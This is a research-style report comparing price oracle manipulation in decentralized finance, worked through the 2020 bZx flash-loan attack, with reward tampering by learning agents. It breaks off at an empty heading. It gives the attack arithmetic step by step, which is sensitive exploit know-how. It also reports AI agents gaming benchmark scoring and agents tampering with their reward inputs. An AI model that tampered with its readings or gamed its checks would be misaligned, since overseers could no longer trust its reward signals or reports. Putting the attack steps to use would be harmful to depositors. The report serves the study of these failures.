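# Price oracle manipulation as a model of reward tampering through sensors and simulator state

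## Price feeds, reward functions and what they have in common

Price oracle manipulation is an attack on financial programs that run on a blockchain. These programs pay out according to a reported price, and the attacker profits by changing the report. Reward tampering is a problem in the design of artificial agents. An agent trained to maximize a number may raise it by interfering with whatever produces it instead of doing the task. In both cases, a fixed rule rewards a certain reading, and whoever receives the reward can interfere with the instrument that produces it.

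Price oracle manipulation has already caused large financial losses. *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, cites a count of 41 such attacks in 2022 that cost $403.2 million. Reward tampering was for a long time mostly a subject of thought experiments. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) reported that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a progression from straightforward exploits to deliberate cheating, then to coordinated autonomous cyberattacks.

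### Smart contracts and price oracles

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, copied across many computers called nodes. Anyone may add to the record under its rules, but nobody may rewrite it. A smart contract is a program stored on this record, with its own data and its own balance of funds. *Introduction to smart contracts*, part of the documentation for Ethereum, the blockchain whose contracts hold the most money, uses Nick Szabo's comparison to a vending machine, whose logic guarantees a snack to anyone who puts in the money and makes a selection. Once deployed, a contract runs as programmed, and by default nobody can delete it or reverse a payment it has made. It pays whenever the conditions in its code are met, even for an odd-looking loan that a bank's staff might turn down. The exchanges, lenders and other services built from smart contracts are called decentralized finance,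 or DeFi.

A contract cannot look up a price on a website. Every node runs the contract's code, and all of them have to arrive at the same result. If each node queried an exchange at a slightly different moment, their answers would differ. *Oracles*, another page of the Ethereum documentation, gives an example in which one node computes 3 and another computes 7 from the same transaction, so the nodes no longer agree on the state of the record. Contracts can therefore use only data already on the chain.

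A price oracle, or price feed, supplies the missing figure. Usually, programs outside the blockchain query one or more sources and send a transaction that writes the answer into an on-chain contract. From then on, the price is ordinary data, the same for every node. The source can be a website, but Duley and colleagues also describe hardware oracles that take their data from probes and sensors. Other feeds take the price from an automated market maker, an on-chain contract that trades two assets out of a pool and uses a formula to derive the price from the pool's contents. Werner, Perez and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoK*, a survey of decentralized finance, that a single trade can move that price a long way if the pool is small.

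The contract receives a reading of an asset's price, and the fact behind that reading is what the asset would sell for. The Ethereum documentation splits the correctness of a reading into authenticity (the data came from the right source) and integrity (nothing altered it on the way). Both are properties of the channel, so a feed can have both and still deliver a ruinous price if somebody has moved the price at the source.

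### From a price to a borrowing limit

Lending contracts turn price readings into money most directly. Because the borrower is an anonymous account, it must deposit assets worth more than the loan as security, called collateral. The contract values the collateral using prices from its oracle.

Suppose a contract lends up to 75 percent of the value of the collateral, and a borrower deposits 10 tokens when the market price is $100 per token. The most they can borrow is 10 × $100 × 0.75, or $750. A borrower who kept the $750 and never repaid would lose tokens worth $1,000, so they have a good reason to repay. If the price falls below a set threshold, the contract lets outsiders, called liquidators, buy the collateral at a discount and close the loan.

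If the reading rises to $400 while the tokens still sell for only $100 elsewhere, the limit becomes $3,000. The borrower can take the $3,000 and abandon tokens worth $1,000, leaving the people who deposited the money $2,000 short. In general, with *q* tokens, a true price *p*, a reading *r* and a lending fraction *c*, the borrower can take out *cqr* and leave behind tokens worth *qp*. Ignoring the cost of moving the reading, walking away is profitable once *r* exceeds *p*/*c*, which is about $133 in this example. The margin that protects the lender against ordinary price swings therefore also absorbs small errors in the feed, but depositors bear the losses from large ones.

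False readings can also hurt borrowers. Duley and colleagues mention a 2020 case in which a manipulated price for the token Dai made sound loans look under-secured and set off liquidations of about $89 million. An attacker does not need to be rich, because DeFi offers flash loans. These require no collateral because the blockchain undoes the whole transaction if the borrower does not repay within it.

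### Agents, observations and rewards

Reinforcement learning gets a program, called the agent, to do a task without spelling out how. The agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step it takes an action, the environment's state changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. For a robot vacuum cleaner, Everitt and colleagues suggest, the state might be the positions of the dirt and the obstacles in the house. Training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. The agent's code need not mention cleaning, because the task is described in the reward function, the rule that produces the numbers.

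Textbooks usually define the reward in terms of the state itself, as if a vacuum cleaner's reward function had direct access to the dirt on the floor. In a working system, the reward function is software and needs inputs, which may come from a camera or a log file. In a simulated environment, they may come from the simulator state, the variables that the simulator keeps in memory and uses to compute what the agent observes. An observation normally covers only part of the state, and some mechanism has to produce it. As with a price feed, the value that the reward function receives can be called a reading. If the dirt sensor reports a clean floor, the vacuum cleaner receives the reward for a clean floor, even if the floor is dirty.

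The observed reward is the number the agent gets, and the intended reward is the number it would get if the scoring matched the designer's purpose. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that earns reward for good summaries. The agent can learn to write better summaries, or it can take control of the measurement and make it report higher scores. A training algorithm that uses only the observed reward will reinforce either behavior.

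Designers commonly assume that the second route is closed, meaning that the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) accept this assumption for an agent inside a sandboxed simulator but reject it for one that acts in the real world, where every reward function sits on a physical computer. The assumption may fail even in a simulator. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right moves inside the game, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set the score directly.

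### Gaming the rule, faking the input, changing the rule

A taxi fare is a tariff multiplied by a distance, which the meter gets from a sensor on the wheel. A driver can raise the fare by taking a longer route, by fitting a device that sends the meter extra pulses so that it registers kilometres the car never drove, or by opening the meter and increasing the tariff. Each method exploits a different part of the arrangement.

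Specification gaming is earning unintended reward from a badly written rule while the readings stay accurate. A taxi driver who takes the long way round does this. The car did cover the distance, but the rule pays for distance when the passenger wanted to arrive. *CyberChainBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find, exploit and repair flaws in smart contracts, provides a recent example. An early version of its scoring gave a bonus of 0.3 for code that compiled, and agents collected the bonus by submitting empty contracts, which did compile.

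The extra pulses are input tampering, which changes the relation between the facts that matter for the task and the readings that the reward function receives. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving. Some such changes are innocent (a robot that turns its head alters what its camera shows), so an exact definition has to allow for a normal range. Duley and colleagues give nearly the same example from finance. In their contract, one party pays the other according to the temperature in a city, and a party with money at stake tampers with the thermometer or bribes the oracle. The same thermometer could also supply readings to a reward function.

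Raising the tariff is reward function tampering, which changes the rule itself, or the feedback that trains the rule, and leaves the inputs alone. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum. Because designers often train reward functions on human judgments, influencing the people who give those judgments also counts as tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares this to a corporation that seeks to influence the legal process itself, which is closer to tampering than gaming the law through loopholes.

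Gaming and tampering need different remedies. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that a better rule can fix gaming, at least in principle. Tampering bypasses or replaces the rule, so improving the rule may achieve nothing, just as a fair taxi tariff doesn't prevent overcharging if someone has altered the wheel sensor.

Published papers use these terms less consistently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses "reward hacking" for both gaming and tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms, divides the field into flawed scoring rules and badly constrained environments, and says the boundary between them is fuzzy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "specification gaming" for the general failure and "reward hacking" for cases where the agent exploits the reward signal or the evaluation mechanism. Everitt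 and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering early in their paper but later call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming". This report avoids that overlap by counting a case as specification gaming only if the readings are accurate.

Some cases remain doubtful. Krakovna and colleagues give an everyday example of specification gaming, in which a student copies the answers to a homework assignment. If the grade is meant to reward correct answers, the teacher's reading is accurate and the student has gamed the rule. If the teacher uses the answers to measure what the student has learned, copying has made that measurement unreliable, and the case looks more like input tampering. The classification depends on what the reading was supposed to measure, which people who write rules often leave unstated.

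### The correspondence

With these terms in place the two fields line up part by part.

| Part | Lending contract | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that matter | State of the market: what the collateral would fetch | State of the world or of the simulated environment |
| Source of the reading | Price feed | Sensor, log or simulator variable |
| Rule | Contract's formula | Reward function |
| Result | Payout | Observed reward |
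| Who gains | Trader | Agent |

The three kinds of misbehaviour also appear in the middle column. A reading of $400 for a $100 token results from input tampering, while a trader who exploits a mistake in the formula at true prices is gaming the specification. Tampering with the rule is possible when a contract can be changed, and Gogol, Killer and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a second survey with the same short title, note that some contracts are upgradable. Werner and colleagues explain that many projects put changes, written as executable code, to a vote among the holders of a special token. In those projects, anyone who gathers enough votes can rewrite the formula.

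The two literatures developed separately, though several authors have drawn parts of the comparison. The closest is *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More* (2016), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, which argues that both fields face the problem of using a simple, inflexible system to regulate a very smart and complex one. The essay discusses incentives and governance broadly and never compares price feeds with the inputs of a reward function. On how rules are specified, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the specification of an AI agent's task to an incomplete contract, one that fails to provide for every situation.

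Other work considers using one field as a tool for the other. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) considers, among other things, whether reinforcement learning could help a feed tune itself by rewarding nodes that report accurately. A forum post, *Crypto ‘oracle protocols’ for AI alignment with real-world data?*, asks whether anyone in the effective altruism movement had written about such feeds as a source of trustworthy data for AI systems. One person replied that they had come across nothing specific. None of these works makes the claim in the table, that an attack on a price feed and an agent's tampering with its reward inputs have the same structure. That claim is an argument by analogy and has to be tested on actual attacks and agents.

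The analogy between price oracle manipulation and reward tampering could fail in at least two ways. First, trading sets a token's price, so a trader who buys enough of the token really does raise its market price, and it is debatable whether the oracle's resulting reading is false. Dirt, by contrast, is on the floor whatever a vacuum cleaner's sensor reports. Second, a trader manipulates a price deliberately to make money, whereas an agent in training may stumble on a trick and repeat it because it was rewarded, without knowing that there is a sensor. Everitt and colleagues partly address this second problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of an agent's decisions, the chance events around it and its rewards. These diagrams help identify the variables an agent could gain by influencing, but they don't show how much the agent has to understand to exploit them.

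## The bZx attack of February 2020: moving the price a contract reads

On 18 February 2020, an attacker manipulated the price feed of bZx, a lending and trading platform on Ethereum. In a single transaction, the attacker more than doubled the price at which bZx valued a token, borrowed against the token, and gained 2,381.41 ether (ETH, Ethereum's own currency), worth about $635,000. The transaction fee was $118.79. In *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the attack from the public blockchain record and calculated how much more it could have earned.

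### How a pool sets its price

bZx took its price from two automated market makers, Uniswap and Kyber. Uniswap is of the simplest kind, a constant-product market maker. Its pool holds *x* units of one asset and *y* units of another, and, fees aside, every trade must leave the product *x*·*y* unchanged. The pool's price for the second asset, in units of the first, is *x*/*y*.

Qin and colleagues illustrate the rule with a pool of 10 ETH and 10 WBTC, a token that stands for bitcoin. At a quoted price of 1 ETH per WBTC, a trader pays in 10 ETH, which brings the pool to 20 ETH. To keep the product at 100, the pool must now hold 5 WBTC, so the trader receives the other 5 and has paid 2 ETH for each, twice the quoted price. Traders call this gap slippage. Doubling the ETH in the pool has quadrupled the pool's price to 20/5, or 4 ETH per WBTC.

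The general case takes two lines of algebra. A trader who pays in an amount *d* leaves reserves of *x* + *d* and *xy*/(*x* + *d*), so the new price is (*x* + *d*)²/*xy*. That is the old price multiplied by (1 + *d*/*x*)². To multiply the price by *k*, the trader sets (1 + *d*/*x*)² = *k* and gets

*d* = *x*(√*k* − 1).

Doubling the price therefore takes a purchase equal to about 41 percent of the pool's reserve *x*, and quadrupling it takes 100 percent. The amount depends on the size of the pool, not on how much other contracts lend based on its price, so a small pool can put a much larger lender at risk. The manipulation also costs the trader less than *d*, because the trader gets tokens in return and can use them as collateral.

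On the day of the attack, the Uniswap pool held 879.757 ETH and 243,441 sUSD, a token designed to be worth one US dollar. One ETH bought about 277 sUSD there, close to the market rate of 268.30. The attacker traded 540 ETH for sUSD in the pool. By the formula, this multiplies the price of sUSD in ETH by (1 + 540/879.757)², or about 2.6, so the rate should fall to about 106 sUSD per ETH. Qin and colleagues report a rate of 106.05 after the trade.

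### Capital and an undisturbed market

The attacker used a flash loan to buy well over $1 million worth of sUSD in all. Because the blockchain undoes any flash loan that the borrower fails to repay, the lender can offer its entire pool to anybody. The largest pool, on the lending platform Aave, held more than $1 billion by September 2020, and Aave charged a fee of 0.09 percent. bZx charged nothing, according to *Flashot* (Cao, Zou and Cheng, 2021). An attacker whose plan fails loses only the transaction fee.

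Using a single transaction also protected the distorted price from arbitrage. When a trader pushes up the price in one pool, arbitrageurs normally sell into that pool and buy elsewhere until the prices agree again, but nobody else can trade in the middle of a transaction. Qin and colleagues compare this to holding a lock on every market involved. The distorted price only had to last until the next instruction in the attacker's program. A feed that averaged prices over time would have defeated the attack. Because nobody could intervene, the attacker could also compute the outcome of every step beforehand from the state of the blockchain.

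Most flash loans don't involve manipulation. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 flash loans on Aave between January and September 2020, used mainly for arbitrage and for liquidating under-secured loans. They see two signs of a malicious flash loan: the borrower benefits from a distorted state that the same transaction created, and the profit comes from other people's funds.

### The transaction, step by step

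The attacker first took a flash loan of 7,500 ETH from bZx itself, then bought sUSD in each of the next three steps.

The attacker overpaid for sUSD in the first two trades, spending 540 ETH on Uniswap and 360 ETH on Kyber, whose formula differs from Uniswap's but also raises the price as people buy. The trades returned about 171 and 177 sUSD per ETH, when the going rate was 268.30. But they moved the two prices that bZx relied on, to 106.05 sUSD per ETH on Uniswap and 108.44 on Kyber.

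The attacker made the third purchase at a fair price, spending 3,517.86 ETH on Synthetix, a market where the other two trades had not moved the sUSD rate. In total, the attacker exchanged 4,417.86 ETH for 1,099,841.39 sUSD.

The attacker then deposited all the sUSD with bZx as collateral. bZx required collateral worth 150 percent of the loan and used whichever of its two prices was less favorable to the borrower, but this gave little protection because the attacker had moved both. At 108.44 sUSD per ETH, each borrowed ETH required only about 162 sUSD of collateral, and bZx lent out 6,799.27 ETH. With the 3,082.14 ETH left over from the flash loan, the attacker had 9,881.41 ETH, repaid the 7,500 ETH flash loan, and kept the rest.

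At the market rate, the abandoned collateral was worth about 4,099 ETH, about 2,700 ETH less than the loan. bZx required collateral worth 150 percent of the loan, which protected it as long as the sUSD price it read was no more than one and a half times the true price. The attacker had pushed that reading to about two and a half times the true price. Without the manipulation, the loan would have been smaller than what the attacker paid for the sUSD.

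The attack is a case of input tampering because bZx needed to know what the collateral would fetch if the borrower disappeared, and the price it read was a badly wrong measure of that. The rest of the market still valued sUSD at the old rate, and the attacker had just bought most of the collateral at that rate in the same transaction. One could object that the reading was true, since Uniswap and Kyber really were quoting about 106 and 108 sUSD per ETH. The objection is weak in this case because those quotes reflected only two small pools.

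### Who lost

Lenders who had deposited money with bZx lost 2,699.97 ETH, by Qin and colleagues' estimate. That is 318.56 ETH more than the attacker gained, and the difference is what the attacker spent to move the price that bZx read. On Uniswap and Kyber, the attacker paid 900 ETH for about 156,000 sUSD, which was worth 581 ETH at the going rate. The overpayment went to the owners of the pools or to whoever later traded the prices back to normal. The lenders lost about 8.5 ETH for each ETH the attacker overpaid.

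bZx had already suffered an attack three days earlier, and it worked differently. On 15 February a trader used bZx's margin trading, in which the platform lends customers money to enlarge their bets. To fill the order, bZx itself swapped 5,637.62 ETH on Uniswap for only 51.35 WBTC, about three times the market price. The trader then sold borrowed WBTC into the inflated pool and eventually made 1,193.69 ETH. bZx's code contained a check that should have cancelled the trade, but the contracts did not invoke it properly. That attack needed no false reading of the value of collateral, and the main fault lay in bZx's own rules. The attack of 18 February worked even though the lending formula did exactly what its designers intended.

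Others soon repeated the method. Cao and colleagues list nine notable flash loan attacks in 2020 and classify five of them as oracle manipulation, including the 18 February attack. The largest, on a platform called Harvest in October, took $26.6 million.

### Handing the attack to an optimizer

The attacker had to choose how much to spend in each of the three markets. Qin and colleagues asked what the best amounts would have been, and treated the question as a problem in constrained optimization. They described every step of the attack as a function that takes the state of the blockchain and an amount chosen by the attacker, and returns a new state:

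*S*ᵢ = *T*ᵢ(*S*ᵢ₋₁; *p*ᵢ).

Here *S*ᵢ₋₁ is the state before step *i*, *p*ᵢ is the amount, and *T*ᵢ is the formula of the platform involved. Chaining the functions gives the final state in terms of the starting state and the amounts. The optimization maximizes the attacker's balance after repaying the flash loan, subject to the platforms' limits. The flash loan could supply at most 7,500 ETH, Synthetix had only 943,837.59 sUSD for sale, Kyber had a maximum price, and bZx had a limited amount of ETH to lend.

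They solved the problem with sequential least squares programming, a general-purpose method, using the free scientific computing library SciPy. Over 1,000 runs, it took an average of 12.9 milliseconds to reach an answer. The model predicted a profit of 6,323.93 ETH. When they ran the attack with the new amounts on a private copy of the blockchain, as it stood one block before the real attack, the profit was 6,262.28 ETH.

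Nobody could have made that profit in February 2020, because the attack would have exceeded a limit on computation that the model left out. Ethereum measures the work a transaction requires in units called gas, and caps the total for each block of transactions. The optimized attack used 11.3 million gas, which was below the cap of 12.5 million when the paper was written but above the cap at the time of the attack. Qin and colleagues found by testing that the transaction stayed below 10 million gas if the Kyber purchase did not exceed 460 ETH. When they added this constraint and ran the optimizer again, the new amounts yielded 4,167.01 ETH for 9.6 million gas. They valued this at about $1.1 million, or 1.73 times the original profit (1.75 times when measured in ETH).

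The table compares the three versions. The Uniswap rates for the optimized versions follow from the constant-product formula.

| | Spent on Uniswap (ETH) | Spent on Kyber (ETH) | Spent on Synthetix (ETH) | Uniswap rate afterwards (sUSD per ETH) | Profit (ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual attack | 540 | 360 | 3,517.86 | 106 | 2,381 |
| Optimized, no gas limit | 898.58 | 546.80 | 3,517.86 | 68 | 6,262 |
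| Optimized, with gas limit | 714.30 | 460 | 3,517.86 | 84 | 4,167 |

The amount spent on Synthetix is the same in every row because the attacker had already bought everything on sale there. All the extra money went into the two markets that set the price bZx read, at worsening prices. In the feasible version, another 274 ETH would have bought only about 2 percent more sUSD. Nearly all the additional profit would have come from bZx valuing each token more highly.

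Given the state and the payout, the optimizer distorted the price reading more than the human attacker had. It adjusted three numbers to increase a fourth, and distorting the reading was the most productive way to do so. Nothing in it represented a price feed or the deception of a lender. Tampering with a reading therefore does not require an intention to deceive, which weakens one objection to comparing traders with agents in training. Because the model omitted the gas limit, the first optimum was an attack that the real blockchain would have rejected, which is a common problem when maximizing an incomplete description.

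The experiment provides only limited evidence about whether machines can find such attacks by themselves. People had invented the attack, and Qin and colleagues had modelled each step by hand and fixed the order. They point out that their program might have to try every combination of possible actions to discover new attacks, and the number of combinations grows explosively. The models were also approximate. For the attack of 15 February, the optimizer's exact amounts did not work on the copied blockchain, so the researchers had to find a workable amount by trial and error before optimizing again.

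### AI agents and past price manipulations

Language models have since automated much of the work that Qin and colleagues did by hand. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (2025), by Gervais and Zhou, who both worked on the 2020 paper, describes A1, a system that gives a language model the address of a contract and tools for examining it. Without being given a sequence of steps or a set of equations, the model writes an attack as a program and runs it on a copy of the blockchain from the relevant date. The system then returns whether the attack made money and, if not, where it failed. The model gets up to five attempts. With six different models, A1 reproduced 26 of 36 past incidents.

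Xiao, Killian and colleagues later ran a larger test, SCONE-bench, in a 2025 project of the AI company Anthropic and the research training program MATS. It uses 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, and scores an agent by the value of the funds it takes in simulation. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts. To rule out recall of published accounts, the researchers looked separately at 34 attacks that took place after the models' training data ended. The best models succeeded on 19 of them.

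In SCONE-bench, agents also differed in how fully they exploited the same flaw, much as the optimizer differed from the attacker. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by draining every pool that listed the vulnerable token. *CyberChainBench* describes how, within a single run, agents make no profit for a long time while they work out the mechanism, often confirm it with a small trial, and then scale up to the full amount within a few steps.

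These totals mix price manipulation with other flaws, such as faulty arithmetic or missing access checks. Price manipulation made up 23 percent of the 541 incidents in *CyberChainBench*. The best agent on that benchmark scored 43.7 percent at writing exploits after being told the type of flaw and the function that contained it. Two studies that isolated price manipulation found that recognizing the flaw was much easier than profiting from it. In *EvoPoC*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 one such incident five times, and it recognized the flaw every time but never produced a working attack. When they supplied organized knowledge about how DeFi protocols work and fail, it succeeded four times out of five. Their full system, built on the same idea, reproduced 85 of 88 past attacks of various kinds.

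The other study, Park and Gleason's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* (April 2026), covered more incidents. It tested an agent running GPT-5.4 on 20 past price manipulations on Ethereum. The agent appeared to solve 10 at first, but it had been looking up the real attackers' transactions. It solved 2 once those lookups were blocked. Guidance drawn from the same 20 incidents raised the figure to 14, so that result is closer to an upper bound than to a fair score. Even when the agent failed, it identified the core flaw. Sometimes it missed a step, and sometimes it found the right strategy but underestimated the profit and gave up. The 2020 optimizer estimated the profit of a known strategy in milliseconds, and Park and Gleason suggest that mathematical optimization tools could help agents with such estimates.

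Stronger models soon did better on at least one case of this kind. In January 2026 an attacker used a flash loan of 280 million USDC, another dollar token, against the platform Makina. According to The Block's *Makina Finance suffers $5 million stablecoin pool exploit* (2026), the attacker used 170 million of it to manipulate the price oracle a pool depended on, then drained about $5 million from the pool. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) included the Makina contract in an updated SCONE-bench of 12 attacks, all reported after the tested models' training data ended. In results published in May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, and no other tested model exploited the Makina contract in eight attempts. The agents in all these tests were told to attack, so the results measure ability but don't show whether an agent with some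 other task would tamper with a price on its own.

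## The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld: a causal diagram of input tampering

Whether an agent with an ordinary task can gain by changing its own readings depends on which variables affect which others. Causal influence diagrams show these dependencies as a graph. Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to analyse input tampering and reward function tampering. Their running example is a gridworld, a toy environment of square tiles, where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area.

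### How to read a causal influence diagram

Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions. Diamond-shaped nodes stand for utilities, whose expected total the agent tries to maximize. Round nodes stand for chance variables, which cover everything else. An arrow into a round or diamond-shaped node means that the variable where the arrow starts may directly affect the one where it ends. An arrow into a square node, called an information link, shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop.

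In the causal diagram of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, the state *S*₁ and the action *A*₁ both have arrows to the next state *S*₂, and *S*₂ has an arrow to the reward *R*₂. An information link from *S*₁ to *A*₁ means that the agent sees the state before it acts.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. Since influence travels only along arrows, influencing a variable *X* can be an instrumental goal only if *X* lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves this rule for diagrams with a single decision. It also proves that whenever such a path exists, some choice of numbers for the diagram creates the incentive, so no test based only on the arrows can rule out more variables.

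The requirement that the path begin at a decision corrected an earlier definition, which asked only whether the agent would benefit from being able to set *X* at will. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that under the earlier definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even when no move could cause this.

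A missing path rules out an incentive whatever the numbers are, but a path doesn't prove that an incentive exists, because the variables along it may barely respond to one another. For example, if a lender takes its price from a pool where the borrower can trade, there is a path from the borrower's trades to the size of the loan. If the Uniswap pool in the bZx attack had been a thousand times larger, spending the entire flash loan of 7,500 ETH there would have moved its price by only 1.7 percent. bZx lent at the less favorable of its two prices, so the attack would have failed, even with the same arrows in the diagram. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the method cannot compare the strength of different incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram must already know the causal relationships.

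### Taping diamonds to the lens

To model input tampering, Everitt and colleagues separate the state of the world, *S*, from the reading that the reward function receives, *O*. They then treat the relation between the two as a variable in its own right, Θᴼ, and write

*O* = *O*(*S*; Θᴼ).

If the camera is clean, Θᴼ has a value that makes a diamond appear in the reading when one is in front of the agent. Θᴼ has a different value if the camera is dirty or doctored.

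In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it. The reward function receives the same view and bases the reward on the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles let the agent alter this view. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to what the agent sees on one nearby tile, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped to part of the camera lens, which travel with the agent. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all.

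The grid contains one real diamond. An agent that pushes it to the goal area earns the intended reward, but an agent that tapes four fake diamonds over its view and then walks to the goal area earns more. The diagram has a path for each method:

- *A*₁ → *S* → *O* → *R* (move the diamond, which changes the view)
- *A*₁ → Θᴼ → *O* → *R* (change the view)

Both paths pass through *O*, so disconnecting the reward from the reading would remove the incentive to work as well as the incentive to cheat. The remedy has to remove the influence of Θᴼ while keeping that of *S*.

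Everitt and colleagues define tampering as pushing Θᴼ outside its intended range. They define Θᴼ in relation to the task-relevant features of the state, here the positions of real diamonds. The full state would be the wrong standard, because a camera with a picture of a diamond in front of it still shows correctly what is there. However, moving a real diamond no longer changes the reading as it should. Everitt and colleagues loosely suggest testing for this by intervening on the relevant feature and observing how the reading changes.

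The same definition helps with the earlier objection that bZx's readings were true. Uniswap's price still accurately reflected the contents of its pool after the attacker's trade, but the feature that mattered to bZx was the price elsewhere. The trade turned an ordinary discrepancy of about 3 percent from the market rate into an abnormal error by a factor of about 2.5. The definition still leaves room for dispute, since somebody has to decide which features matter and how much variation is normal.

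### Shared and separate observations

In this gridworld, the agent and the reward function share a view, so an agent that fakes diamonds by taping over the lens can no longer see where it is going. In the diagram, the reading affects later rewards both directly and through the agent's later actions, and an accurate reading guides those actions better than an inflated one. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can tamper with that camera and keep its own view clear. Everitt and colleagues conclude that separate observations strengthen the net incentive to tamper.

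Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), had found a similar difference among idealized agents with unlimited computing power. They gave each agent a "delusion box", a program between the world and the agent's senses that can change what the agent observes. The box initially passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite the program as part of its action.

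Their reinforcement learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, alongside its other observations. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step and leave the rest alone. Let *P* be the probability that the agent assigns to the box existing, and *r̄* the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *Pr̄* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in a world with no box. The first quantity is larger once

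*P* > 1/(2 − *r̄*).

An agent that averages 0.5 by honest work will therefore start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. If it averages 0.9 by honest work, that threshold rises to about 91 percent.

Ring and Orseau also considered an agent that pursues a goal defined by its observations and one that tries to predict its observations. Both use the box too, but to do so they must replace their own observations, which blinds them to the world. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it learns little from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them. The reinforcement learning agent is the most worrying of the four because it can feed its reward function false inputs and still see the world clearly enough to protect the arrangement.

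### The diagram of the bZx attack

The bZx attacker was in this stronger position. The attacker could see the going rate for sUSD, while bZx read only the rates on Uniswap and Kyber. The attacker therefore lost no information by distorting those rates, and even bought most of the collateral at the going rate.

The attack is also unusually simple to diagram. A flash loan attack runs as one transaction with its steps fixed in advance, so the attacker makes a single decision, and the path rule from *Agent Incentives* applies directly. The table lists the nodes.

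| Node | Type | Meaning in the attack | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | Decision | ETH to spend on Uniswap, Kyber and Synthetix | State of the blockchain beforehand (information link) |
| *S* | Chance | Market rate for sUSD, 268.30 per ETH | None |
| Θᴼ | Chance | Effect of the trades on the Uniswap and Kyber rates | *A* |
| *O* | Chance | Rate bZx used, 108.44 sUSD per ETH | *S*, Θᴼ |
| *Q* | Chance | Collateral deposited, 1,099,841.39 sUSD | *A* |
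| *L* | Chance | Loan from bZx, 6,799.27 ETH | *O*, *Q* |
| *U* | Utility | ETH left after repaying the flash loan, 2,381.41 | *A*, *L* |

The attacker's decision affects the profit along three paths. Spending ETH lowers the profit directly (*A* → *U*). Buying more sUSD raises the loan by adding collateral (*A* → *Q* → *L* → *U*), which is how an honest borrower gets a larger loan. The third path (*A* → Θᴼ → *O* → *L* → *U*) corresponds to taping diamonds to the lens.

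In the gridworld, the agent's work affects the reward only through the reading, so a designer who removed every path from the agent's actions to the reading would also stop the reward from responding to that work. A borrower, by contrast, has no legitimate need to influence the price of the collateral, so a lender could remove every path from the borrower's decision to the price reading without harming honest customers.

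### Holding the reading fixed

Because Qin and colleagues recorded every amount, it is possible to calculate how much the path through the reading was worth. *Agent Incentives* defines an incentive by a comparison of this sort. It takes the agent's expected utility and asks whether that would change if *X* had the value it would have had under a different decision, while the original decision continued to affect everything else as before. In symbols, there is an incentive to control *X* if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision *d* gives

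E[*U* with *X* as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[*U*].

In the bZx attack, let *X* be the price reading, and let *d* be a decision to leave Uniswap and Kyber alone. The attacker still spends the same ETH and deposits the same sUSD, but bZx values the deposit at the market rate of 268.30 sUSD per ETH. With collateral of 150 percent, the loan would have been

1,099,841.39 ÷ (268.30 × 1.5) ≈ 2,733 ETH.

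The attacker had 3,082 ETH left from the flash loan. Adding the smaller loan would have brought the total to 5,815 ETH, 1,685 ETH short of the 7,500 needed for repayment, so the blockchain would have undone the whole transaction. The distorted reading added 4,066 ETH to the loan, more than the entire profit of 2,381 ETH.

If the attacker had sold the sUSD at the market rate instead of borrowing against it, they would still have lost the 319 ETH they overpaid on Uniswap and Kyber. With the same purchases, the attack broke even only if bZx's reading fell to about 166 sUSD per ETH.

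The formal definition concerns optimal decisions. Qin and colleagues showed that the attacker's amounts were not optimal, but the better amounts they found distorted the reading further, so this does not weaken the conclusion. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) refines this kind of analysis by distinguishing the variables that give an agent a reason for its policy from the specific outcomes that give it that reason. Here the variable is bZx's reading, and the outcome is a reading below about 166, which gave the attacker a reason to trade at a loss.

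### Remedies that protect the rule

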